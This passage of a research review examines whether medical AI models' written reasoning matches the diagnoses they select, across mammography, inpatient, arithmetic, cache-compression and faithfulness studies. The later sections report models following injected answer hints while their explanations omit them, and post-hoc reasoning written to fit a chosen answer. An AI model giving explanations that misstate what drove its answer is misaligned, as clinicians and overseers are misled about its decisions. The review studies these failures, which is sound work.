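Neither percentage applies to the model's outputs in general, because the unfinished outputs came disproportionately from cases that were difficult for the model. After reinforcement learning, it was right in 54 of the 94 cases where the program had to request an answer (57%), compared with 285 of the 340 that it finished by itself (84%). A model that has alternated between diagnoses for 3,000 tokens may also be more likely to switch when the program interrupts it.

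The study has no equivalent comparison for the 340 finished outputs, so it would also be wrong to divide the eight mismatches by all 434 cases and report a rate of 2%. In 338 of the finished outputs, the selected diagnosis appeared at least twice in the last 500 tokens of the trace, so the model rarely returned a disease that it had not recently discussed. This doesn't establish that the trace supported the diagnosis, because the model also mentions diagnoses in order to reject them.

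The number of unfinished outputs also depends heavily on the test settings. In an earlier run with a different prompt and a limit of about 4,096 tokens, 193 of the 434 cases ended without an accepted answer. Comparing only the unfinished traces in that run would have covered a different and much larger group of cases.

### Mammograms

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with their explanations on breast images. They tested four openly available models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two medical (MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B) and two general (Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B). One task was to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard assessment that determines what happens after a mammogram. Category 0 means the patient needs more imaging, 1 means nothing is abnormal, and the highest category, 6,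 means a biopsy has already confirmed cancer. The other task was to grade breast density from A to D, which describes the tissue and is not a diagnosis.

The prompt specifies an option letter, then a confidence score for every option, then a one-sentence explanation, so the rationale comes after the answer. A program assigns the explanation a category based on either an explicit label or a standard description. For example, it maps "no abnormality" to BI-RADS 1.

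Nam and colleagues then sorted the outputs into four cells according to whether the answer and the explanation each matched the reference category. On 5,106 BI-RADS questions from a screening collection called RSNA, the cell with a wrong answer and a correct explanation contained less than 5% of outputs for every model. The largest cell was the one where both were wrong:

| Model | Answer correct | Explanation correct | Both wrong |
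|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 35.8% | 56% |
| Lingshu-7B | 12.3% | 16.6% | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.9% | 11.4% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.7% | 7.1% | 92% |

The results for density were less extreme. Both were wrong in 52% to 67% of outputs and both were right in 32% to 48%.

Nam and colleagues describe outputs where the answer and the explanation are both wrong as agreement, but their definition doesn't require the two to be wrong in the same way. If the correct category is 1, a model could answer 2 and describe a finding that belongs in category 4. This clear mismatch would still go into the "both wrong" cell.

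The published numbers do allow a minimum estimate. If exactly one of the two is correct, they must differ. Let *p* be the percentage of correct answers, *q* the percentage of correct explanations and *D* the percentage where both are wrong. Then

$$\text{Exactly one correct} = 2(100-D)-p-q$$

For MedGemma-4B, this gives a minimum of 2 × 44 − 42.4 − 35.8, or about 10%. For the other three models, the minimum is about 3% to 5%. The maximum is far higher, because every output in the "both wrong" cell could also be a mismatch. MedGemma-4B's true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 66%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 5% to 97%. Comparing the two categories directly in each output would remove this uncertainty.

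The figure of less than 5% for correct explanations with wrong answers is also less reassuring than it looks, because Qwen2-VL-7B gave too few correct explanations for it to be high. When the model's explanation did point to the correct category, its answer was wrong more than half the time, compared with about one time in twenty for MedGemma-4B.

Lingshu-7B's results were very different on a second collection, EMBED, where each question covers a full exam of 1 to 15 images. The model selected the correct BI-RADS category in 10.3% of exams, but its explanation pointed to the correct one in 57.6%. In 54.6% of its outputs, the answer was wrong and the explanation was correct. By the same arithmetic as before, its answer and explanation conflicted in at least 62% of outputs. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing the same wrong category regardless of what its explanation described.

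BI-RADS 1 is the correct category for 62.1% of the EMBED exams, so a model that described every exam as normal would have given more correct explanations than Lingshu-7B did. Lingshu-7B's correct explanations therefore don't show that it could read the exams and only failed to report the result.

Lingshu-7B's results also show that a mismatch rate on one test can be a poor guide to the rate on another. Its reasoning supported a different option from the one it selected in 4.3% of outputs in *MedAD-R1*, and its minimum mismatch rate was about 5% on the RSNA exams, but its rate on EMBED was 62%.

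Errors by the program that reads the explanations make all of these figures less certain. In a sample of 120 RSNA explanations, it assigned the same category as a human annotator 80.8% of the time. In a larger check of about 8,000 explanations, it agreed with a judge model on about 71% overall and on only 58% of Lingshu-7B's BI-RADS explanations. Errors at these rates could account for much of the apparent 3% to 10% minimum, and could also hide some real mismatches. A rate of 62% is harder to explain this way, although the hand-labeled sample included no EMBED explanations.

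The program also could not assign a category to some explanations, so Nam and colleagues left them out of the comparison. These explanations made up about a third of Qwen2-VL-7B's output on the RSNA BI-RADS task. In *MedAD-R1*, reasoning that supports no option counts against consistency, so a model that gives vague explanations would score worse there than in Nam and colleagues' comparison.

The count probably also omits some implicit mismatches. For one exam whose reference category was BI-RADS 0, InternVL3-8B answered correctly but described a normal breast, which belongs in category 1. Nam and colleagues nevertheless discuss this case among those where answer and explanation agree. MedGemma-4B also described a normal breast and answered BI-RADS 1, which was marked wrong although it followed from the description. Nam and colleagues describe such gaps between findings and category as routine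 but give no count.

All the figures above come from one arrangement of the answer options. Shuffling the options and adding fillers such as "Not Applicable" changed between 40% and 99% of the answers on RSNA, depending on the model and task. Other arrangements might therefore give different mismatch rates.

### Frontier models on hospital cases

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* provides the best evidence that mismatches are uncommon in stronger models. It evaluates ten models that were at the frontier in late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the records of adult and child inpatients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. The records contained clinical notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Panels of two specialists agreed on reference diagnoses, and three judge models then scored each model's diagnosis and clinical reasoning from 1 to 5. The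 two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85.

The correlation should be lower if these models often argued for the right disease and then selected the wrong one, or the reverse. But both scores measure closeness to the experts, not whether the reasoning supports the model's own diagnosis. Suppose the model argues that the invented patient has had a heart attack and then selects pneumonia. This is a severe mismatch, but it strengthens the correlation because the panel's diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, so the reasoning and the diagnosis both get low scores.

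A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose judges mark the reasoning and the diagnosis in 1,000 outputs as simply right or wrong. Both are right in 600 and both are wrong in 350. In the other 50, only one is right, with 25 cases each way. The correlation is

$$\frac{0.60\times0.35-0.025\times0.025}{0.625\times0.375}\approx0.89$$

If the reasoning and the diagnosis point to the same wrong disease in all 350 cases where both are wrong, the mismatch rate is 5%. If they point to different wrong diseases every time, it is 40%. The correlation is 0.89 either way. The real scores have five levels and capture partial credit, but their correlation doesn't determine the mismatch rate either.

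The scoring procedure may also have strengthened the correlation. The same judges gave both scores, so a good impression of the diagnosis could have influenced their view of the reasoning. The paper is also unclear about what the judges compared the reasoning with. It says in one passage that they had no access to the experts' reasoning, but in another it describes human reviewers who did see it and whose conditions supposedly resembled those of the judges. If the judges had only the reference diagnoses, they would have had to grade the reasoning largely by the disease it favored, so the two scores would rise and fall together almost automatically.

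Running back-inference on these same outputs would give a direct answer.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The definition of disagreement alone can change a model's rate several-fold. The same HuatuoGPT-Vision outputs in *MedAD-R1* give a disagreement rate of 67.5% if INSUFFICIENT verdicts (given to vague outputs) count as disagreement, 8.6% if only contradictions count, and 20.9% if the vague outputs are also excluded from the total. Nam and colleagues similarly exclude explanations that their program can't read.

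The studies also sample different material, so an average of their rates would combine easy questions about scan types, difficult breast assessments, and traces that a token limit cut off. The two clinicians who reviewed selected MamaReason cases also reached very different counts from the same 35 outputs.

| Source and group | Denominator | What counts as disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
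| Zhang and colleagues, 14 general models | 260,125 outputs per model, few about a disease | Panel infers another option or returns INSUFFICIENT | 3–8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MedVLM-R1, HuatuoGPT-Vision and LLaVA-Med | 260,125 outputs per model | Same as above | 61–69%, of which 2–9 points are contradictions |
| Adewuyi and colleagues, SFT version | 75 unfinished traces with a stated diagnosis | Later answer has a different name | 17 (23%) |
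| Adewuyi and colleagues, RL version | 75 unfinished traces with a stated diagnosis | Later answer has a different name | 8 (11%) |
| Adewuyi and colleagues, clinician review | 35 selected cases, mostly marked wrong | Clinician judges reasoning and answer inconsistent | 9 (26%) for one clinician, 1 (3%) for the other |
| Nam and colleagues, four models on RSNA BI-RADS | Outputs with a readable explanation, from 5,106 questions | Exactly one of answer and explanation is correct | About 3–10%, a minimum |
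| Nam and colleagues, Lingshu-7B on EMBED BI-RADS | Outputs with a readable explanation, from about 14,300 exams | Exactly one of answer and explanation is correct | About 62%, a minimum |
| *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, ten models | Up to 300 expert-reviewed cases per model | No direct comparison; both scores measure closeness to experts | Correlation of 0.85, no mismatch rate |

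## Why can a model argue for one diagnosis and select another?

A model that writes a reasoning trace draws its answer from a probability distribution that depends on both the case and the trace:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{case},\text{trace})$$

The case description is still part of the input when the model selects a diagnosis, so a phrase in it can affect the selection directly, regardless of the conclusion in the model's reasoning trace. Training usually makes that conclusion by far the most probable answer, but doesn't guarantee that the model will select it.

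Take the invented patient with the knee replacement, and consider only pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The log-odds of pneumonia are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of embolism, so zero means the two are equally likely. Suppose the case text adds 2.0 in favor of pneumonia and the trace adds 1.5 in favor of embolism. Then

$$\log\frac{p(\text{pneumonia})}{p(\text{embolism})}=2.0-1.5=0.5,\qquad p(\text{pneumonia})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx0.62$$

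The model would select pneumonia about 62% of the time after writing a reasoning trace that argues for embolism, compared with 88% of the time without the trace. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored its own reasoning, because the trace can make pneumonia much less likely and still leave it the most likely answer.

Random sampling can also produce a mismatch. If the trace added 3.0 for embolism, pneumonia would still have a probability of 27%, so a program that samples its answer would return pneumonia in about 27% of runs. A program that always takes the most probable answer would return embolism every time. Repeating the answer step with the trace held fixed would show how much of the mismatch rate comes from sampling.

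Real models don't compute two separate contributions and add them, and the effect of a finding in the case may depend on how it is described in the trace. The example is still useful because researchers can hide either input. With these numbers, the model selects pneumonia 88% of the time when the trace is hidden, and embolism 82% of the time when the case is hidden.

Several things could lead a model to select a diagnosis other than the one its reasoning trace concludes. The table pairs each with a change that should reduce the mismatches it causes.

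| Possible cause | Change that should reduce the mismatches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pull from familiar case patterns | Hide the case and answer from the trace alone | Plausible in medicine |
| Right disease, wrong option letter | Ask for the disease name | Plausible in medicine |
| Answer forced too early | Let the model finish its trace | Mismatches demonstrated in a medical model; the interruption is a plausible cause |
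| Correction in the answer only | Prompt the model to recheck its trace | Demonstrated in mathematics, plausible in medicine |
| Part of the trace missing from memory | Restore the full memory | Effects on answers and reasoning demonstrated in medical calculation; effect on mismatches plausible |

### A pull from familiar cases

Language models learn which diagnoses tend to accompany which descriptions. A model might favor pneumonia because of sudden breathlessness with chest pain before it has taken the patient's recent surgery into account.

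A very short description can be enough to suggest a diagnosis. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to diagnose emergency patients from the records available at admission. The model recovered 54% of the diagnoses that the evidence clearly supported when given the full record, and 33% when given only the demographics and chief complaint.

Some of those diagnoses may follow reasonably from the complaint. The result also doesn't show that a first impression can override a trace. If first impressions do override traces, the diagnosis a model selects in a mismatch should usually be the one it would have selected without a trace.

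### The wrong option letter

On a multiple-choice question, the model has to select a disease and then return its letter. It could select embolism but match it to the wrong letter, answering B (pneumonia) instead of C. The result would look exactly like the original example, even though the model never ranked pneumonia above embolism.

These mistakes should often produce diagnoses that make little sense for the patient. The model would be as likely to select pneumothorax as pneumonia, unless it also tends to select a particular position in the list. Asking for the letter and the name together would expose some of these mistakes, since "C, pneumonia" is visibly wrong if C is a different diagnosis.

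Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) report a result that hints at such errors in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-32B medical exam questions with the correct answers and asked it to write reasoning that led to those answers. A program then extracted the final option from each trace and discarded the traces with a wrong option, which made up less than 5%. Even a small percentage is surprising when the prompt contains the answer. In some of these traces, the model could have argued for the correct answer but written the wrong letter. It may also have reasoned its way to another option, or the program may have misread the text.

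### An answer forced too early

A token limit can stop a trace before the model has finished weighing the alternatives. In the invented case, the trace might name embolism as the leading diagnosis but stop before explaining why the clear X-ray counts against pneumonia. If the shortened trace adds only 0.5 for embolism, the probability of pneumonia rises from 62% to 82%.

Mismatches occur in MamaReason's unfinished outputs, but this doesn't establish that the interruption caused them. Rerunning the same cases with a higher output limit would help separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the cases.

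The answer format also matters. A model can keep working on the problem after its reasoning trace if it is allowed to write several sentences, but not if it must answer with a single letter.

### Corrections that appear only in the answer

The best evidence that a model's final answer can differ from the conclusion of its reasoning trace comes from arithmetic problems. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace that contained a calculation error. The tested model then finished the trace and gave an answer. A grading program checked the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

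In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text adds three and four to get six. R1-32B used that wrong sum in its trace and concluded that she earns $20, but then gave the correct answer of $18.

The R1 models gave a correct answer after a wrong reasoning trace in 55% to 77% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 41% to 58% of cases on the harder MATH500 set. Qwen3-4B did so less often because it more often corrected the error within the trace.

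Phan and colleagues also varied the conditions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems with a wrong trace and a correct answer:

| Condition | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error inserted, model continues the trace | 55 | 77 | 74 | 20 |
| "Wait" added to prompt a second look | 22 | 31 | 30 | 3 |
| Trace closed right after the error | 67 | 78 | 80 | 81 |
| Question hidden | 41 | 62 | 67 | 12 |
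| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 32 | 55 | 63 | 12 |

Adding "Wait" lowered the rate on these problems because the models then made more of their corrections in the trace, but it raised the rate slightly on MATH500.

Memorized answers to a public test set can't be the main reason the models give correct answers after wrong traces. To check this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings. The R1 models still gave correct answers after wrong traces in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B did in 49%.

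The models may instead have solved the problem again without using the trace's reasoning. Phan and colleagues hid the question to rule this out, leaving only the corrupted trace. But in the published example, the trace still contains the problem's numbers (the 16 eggs, the three, the four and the price). R1-32B could have redone the sum from these without relying on the trace's conclusion. The experiment shows that the model didn't need the original question, which is a weaker result than Phan and colleagues claim.

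The correction is described as hidden, but in the examples it is missing only from the trace. The answer section contains a full calculation, starting with 3 + 4 = 7, so a reader of both parts can see the conflict. That section also gave the model plenty of room to redo the calculation. A medical model that must return a single letter lacks that room and might correct its errors much less often.

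The researchers also looked for an internal sign of error detection. They averaged the model's activations (its internal numerical states) while it wrote correct answers after wrong traces, and subtracted the average for correct answers after correct traces. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activations made the model recover more often, raising its accuracy on the corrupted GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

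But it may partly reflect the presence of a corrupted trace. A classifier trained on the same comparison labeled 64% to 68% of the failed recoveries as successful, though it should have labeled very few that way if it tracked only recovery. A second classifier, trained only on runs with corrupted traces, gives better evidence. It separated successful from failed recoveries with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

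Without inserted errors, correct answers after wrong traces fell to between 0% and 1.9% of outputs, and wrong answers after correct traces made up between 0% and 0.7%. These figures leave out cases where the trace and the answer were wrong in different ways, but they suggest that in mathematics the models normally give the answer their trace reached. The experiment shows that a model can depart from its trace but provides little evidence of how often it does so on its own.

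The numbers in Janet's arithmetic problem determine the answer, so a model that starts again will probably reach it, but the findings in a medical case seldom determine the diagnosis so firmly. In log-odds terms, a model switches away from the diagnosis in its trace when the direct influence of the case outweighs that of the trace, whether the switch corrects an error or introduces one. MamaReason's late switch to osteosarcoma, which was correct, may be an example of such a correction. A training method that only made answers follow traces more closely would risk losing these corrections.

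### When the model loses part of its trace

How a hospital or vendor runs a model can also matter. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Long traces make this cache large, so operators may compress it. Eviction methods delete the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. Quantization keeps every entry but stores it less precisely.

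After eviction, a clinician can still read the whole trace, but the model writes its answer with access to only part of it.

*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) measured how compressing a model's cache affects its answers and reasoning. The model first wrote a trace with its full cache. The researchers then loaded the question and trace again, compressed only the part of the cache that held the trace, and let the model write its answer. They did this with each of ten eviction methods and one quantization method. The trace was identical each time, so any differences had to arise in what the model wrote afterwards.

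Their medical task was MedCalc-Bench, a set of 1,100 questions in which the model takes values from a patient's note and applies a clinical formula. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answer and the reasoning separately. In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence stating a false answer at the start, middle or end of the trace. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Full cache | Quantization | Ten eviction methods |
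|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.8% | 44.0% | 33.6–41.5% |
| Share of correct answers with flawed reasoning | 6.2% | 8.6% | 13.3–21.3% |
| Answer unchanged despite the false statement | 96.2% | 92.1% | 34.9–68.9% |
| Model adopted the false answer | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.8–14.0% |

Under LagKV, the most accurate eviction method on this task, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning more than doubled, from 6.2% to 13.4%. A hospital that checked only the answers could easily miss this change. Both shares varied by three or four points across three runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

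The inserted statements mostly made answers unstable. Under another eviction method, SnapKV, the answer changed in 35% of tests, but the model adopted the false value in only 9%. Most of the other changed answers must have been some third value.

Cache eviction did not make every model's reasoning much worse. In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, 7.7% of correct answers had flawed reasoning with the full cache, compared with 7.9% to 9.4% under four eviction methods. However, its answers became easier to disturb, and the share that stayed unchanged fell from 97.8% to between 56% and 75%.

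The main tests used deliberately severe compression. Eviction kept 256 tokens of each trace, about a fifth of the typical length for medical calculation. When more tokens were kept, Qwen3-8B reasoned almost as well as normal on this task, although false statements still changed its answers more often than with the full cache. Ai and colleagues tested medical calculation only by replaying finished traces. In ordinary use, compression would also affect the trace as the model writes it.

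A model's reasoning can also contain an error and still match its final answer. In one output, the model calculated a body mass index of about 18.1, wrongly placed it in the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9, and then computed the patient's kidney function correctly. The final number still followed from the other steps. To measure mismatches, researchers would need to compare the diagnosis in the reasoning trace with the selected one at each level of compression. Until they do, a mismatch rate measured with a full cache may not apply to a hospital that runs the same model with a compressed cache.

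### Training rationales written from known answers

A model may also learn from its training examples that an argument need not match the answer. Developers want many worked medical cases and often have another language model write the reasoning. They may give that model the correct diagnosis in advance to make sure the reasoning reaches it.

Ferrazzi and colleagues generated more than 500,000 reasoning traces in English, Italian and Spanish by giving Qwen3-32B medical background from Wikipedia, a question, the answer options and the correct answer. They designed the prompt to encourage the model to explore several potential answers before concluding, because otherwise it might just state the one it had been given. The finished traces read like a search for the diagnosis, although the prompt already contained the answer.

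In *EarlyDx*, a language model received the evidence available when a patient was admitted and a diagnosis recorded for that emergency visit, and wrote a rationale connecting the two. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on these rationales.

Knowing the answer isn't necessarily a problem. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{trace}\mid\text{case},\text{answer})\propto p(\text{trace}\mid\text{case})\;p(\text{answer}\mid\text{case},\text{trace})$$

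A writer that followed this rule exactly would produce good training examples, because it would favor traces that are natural for the case and make the correct answer likely. But a model with the answer in its prompt can ignore the rule and copy the answer, whatever its trace supports. It could argue more strongly for pneumonia than for embolism, add that embolism nevertheless fits best, and finish with C. The filter that Ferrazzi and colleagues used would keep this trace, since it checks only the final option. An outcome-only reward doesn't check the reasoning either, and Lin and colleagues found that answers became less consistent with the reasoning under such a reward.

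The *EarlyDx* data pose another risk, because the evidence at admission often doesn't establish the recorded diagnosis. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the diagnoses by how well that evidence supported them. They dropped the unsupported ones, but about 53% of the rest had only indirect support, such as a related home medication. A rationale for one of these diagnoses has to support a conclusion that a careful reader of the same record might not reach.

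Such examples could teach a model to jump to a conclusion that its argument doesn't support, which would increase implicit mismatches. They could also teach it to pick a diagnosis from its first impression and then write a convincing case for it. That habit would lower the mismatch rate, because the rationale would always support the selected diagnosis, but the rationale would be less informative about how the model chose it.

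The published results mostly concern whether the trained models choose correctly. When Ferrazzi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions and answers alone, its average accuracy was 51.6%. Adding reasoning traces raised this to 54.3%, and basing the traces on Wikipedia raised it to 56.7%. The two sets of traces differed in background material but not in whether their writer knew the answer. Eleven doctors also reviewed 75 outputs for overlooked findings, medical errors and faulty logic, and the main problem they found was a lack of medical knowledge. Ferrazzi and colleagues warn against treating the traces as faithful explanations of how the model decides.

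Li and colleagues also report large gains in diagnosis. On diagnoses with clear support, their model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for the best model without this training. Neither paper's main results compare the diagnosis a rationale supports with the one the model selects, so they don't show whether this kind of training makes mismatches more or less common.

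To test directly whether a trace writer's knowledge of the correct answer affects how often a model's rationale and selected diagnosis agree, researchers could train two copies of one model on traces for the same cases. The writer would see the answer when producing traces for one copy but not for the other, and the researchers would keep only the unaided traces that reached the correct answer. This filtering tends to remove the hardest cases, so both copies should train only on cases for which both methods produced a usable trace. The researchers could then use back-inference on new cases to compare how often each copy's rationale and selected diagnosis agree.

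## If rationale and diagnosis agree, did the rationale produce the diagnosis?

Suppose the model in the invented case argues for pulmonary embolism and also selects it. The output would pass both a comparison of names and back-inference, even if the model had chosen the diagnosis because of a nurse's note reading "?PE" and then written an argument to fit. Checking for agreement therefore can't show whether the rationale led to the diagnosis or only justifies it.

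A rationale can't have influenced a diagnosis that the model gave first. In Nam and colleagues' mammography tests, for example, the explanation came after the option letter. Even when the reasoning comes first, the model may already favor one diagnosis when it begins. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that rationalize a predetermined answer.

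A rationale that had no influence on the diagnosis can still be faithful. A doctor might recognize an embolism at a glance and only afterwards list the patient's surgery and fast pulse. Her list is accurate if those findings prompted the diagnosis. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a reasoning trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Researchers have to change the trace to find out whether it drives the answer. Testing whether it describes the real influences requires changing the findings it cites, or adding an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it.

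### Where the tests came from

The main tests come from research on general reasoning, which *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) planted biasing cues in prompts and found that the cues could steer answers without appearing in the explanations. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) altered the reasoning trace by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used planted hints again.

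In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested for both agreement and influence. They recorded a model's normal output, then ran the model again with a flawed argument for a different answer already placed in its reasoning trace. An output counted as faithful only if the reasoning was consistent with the answer in both runs and the planted argument changed either the answer or the conclusion of the reasoning. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed.

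Most of those failures were inconsistencies between parts of an output, so the figure doesn't show how often a consistent rationale had no influence on the answer. The definition also penalizes some good behavior. If a model notices the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, the output counts as unfaithful because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

### Three probes of closed models

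In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to medicine. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same random sample of 100 MedQA questions and ran three probes: step ablation, answer position and hint injection.

For step ablation, each model answered with up to five reasoning steps, each including an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with a "redacted" marker and asked again. They called a step causal if the answer changed. By this measure, only 10% of ChatGPT's steps, 12% of Claude's and 11% of Gemini's were individually causal.

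This procedure removes a finding from the case rather than a step from the written reasoning, and the model then reasons afresh about the altered case. It therefore tests whether the cited findings affected the answer, but provides no direct evidence about whether the reasoning did.

The redaction can also leave the same finding elsewhere in the case. In the published example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and large vacuoles full of microbes in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. After the researchers redact "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentions his repeated hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a model that relied on the infections could give the same diagnosis as before.

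Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. They base this on the share of removals that turned a correct answer wrong and the share that turned a wrong answer correct.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers made wrong | Wrong answers made correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 11% | 14% |
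| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 9% | 22% |

The two rates have very different denominators. ChatGPT began with 92 correct answers and eight wrong ones, so 5% of the correct answers is about 4.6 questions and 31% of the wrong ones is about 2.5. Harm was therefore about twice as common as help for ChatGPT. By the same calculation, it was about three times as common for Gemini and five times for Claude. This is consistent with the fall in accuracy for all three models.

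The second probe tested whether the position of the correct option affected the answer. The researchers put three solved examples before each question, all with the correct answer at B. When the correct answer to the test question was elsewhere, the models wrongly picked B only 1% to 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned position. The cue rarely led the models to choose B, so there was little positional influence to mention in the explanations.

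Gemini may have reacted in the opposite direction, avoiding B after B had appeared three times in a row. It was right 80% of the time when the correct answer was at B and 97% when it was elsewhere, compared with 87% without the cue. If it did avoid B, its explanations left out a real influence, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the effect of position as minimal.

The clearest result came from hint injection, in which the researchers added a sentence such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. Claude followed wrong hints in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy dropped from 89% to 20% for Claude, from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. Random variation between runs could hardly explain changes that large, so the hint must have caused most of them.

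Afolabi and colleagues used text rules to search the models' explanations for mentions of a wrong hint. The rules found none from ChatGPT or Gemini, but found that Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 cases. Claude followed the hint in 41 of those 51 cases and in 39 of the other 49, about 80% either way. The rules search for the word "hint", so they would miss an explanation that attributed the answer to "the information provided".

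A model that follows a user's explicit guidance isn't necessarily malfunctioning, but its explanation may mislead a clinician by presenting a suggestion from the prompt as a conclusion from the clinical findings. Afolabi and colleagues didn't measure how many explanations argued for the hinted option, so their results don't show how many would pass a mismatch check.

### The Causal Faithfulness Score

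Bolla and colleagues used 150 MedQA questions for their test, in which they removed the concepts that six models had cited. For each model and question, they calculated a Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS), the share of removals that changed the answer:

$$\text{CFS}(q,m)=\frac{|\{c\in C:\;A(q\setminus c)\neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

Here *C* is the set of concepts that model *m* cites for question *q*, *A(q)* is its original answer, and *A(q∖c)* is its answer after concept *c* is removed. A score of 1 means every removal changed the answer.

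Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which finding further evaluation would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini selected A, a low level of parathyroid hormone, because it suspected DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all of these problems. It cited five concepts:

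| Cited concept | Did the answer change after removal? |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes, to B |
| Maternal substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's own inferences, not findings in the case as printed, and it is unclear what the researchers removed for these two. If they deleted nothing, the model answered the same question twice and gave different answers. If they deleted the option about parathyroid hormone, they removed the answer itself. The score would be one out of three if it counted only the concepts with a basis in the patient's description.

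Bolla and colleagues report a mean score of 0.233 over all models and questions. Their means for correct answers (0.212) and incorrect answers (0.398) imply an overall mean of 0.25 when weighted by the number of answers in each group. This discrepancy is small, but the score has a more serious problem.

### How often would the answer have changed anyway?

Random sampling alone can change a model's answer. If the answer changes in 30% of repeats of the same prompt, removing irrelevant concepts will still produce a score of about 0.30. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how often the answer changes when nothing important has changed.

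Bolla and colleagues collected data that give a rough idea of this baseline, though they didn't subtract it. They asked each question ten times unchanged, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers vary. They also asked three paraphrases of each question. The last column below is the share of repeats that differed from the most common answer, assuming they defined consistency as the share that matched it.

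| Model | Answer changed after removing a concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase | Unchanged repeats with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, removing a cited concept changed the answer more often than paraphrasing did, which suggests that some of the cited concepts influenced the answer. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax changed their answers about equally often in both tests. OpenBioLLM changed its answer far more often after a paraphrase than after a cited concept was removed.

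A simple model shows how much the baseline matters. Let *s* be the share of cited concepts that matter, and suppose that removing one of them always changes the answer. Removing any other concept changes the answer at the baseline rate *r*. Then

$$\text{CFS}=s+(1-s)\,r,\qquad s=\frac{\text{CFS}-r}{1-r}$$

On average, 12% of unchanged repeats gave a different answer from the most common one. Two randomly chosen runs would differ more often than that, but at most twice as often, so *r* lies between about 12% and 24%. With a mean score of 0.25, the share of concepts that mattered would be about 15% if *r* is 12% and about 1% if *r* is 24%. This assumes that the removal tests also used a temperature of 0.7, which Bolla and colleagues don't specify.

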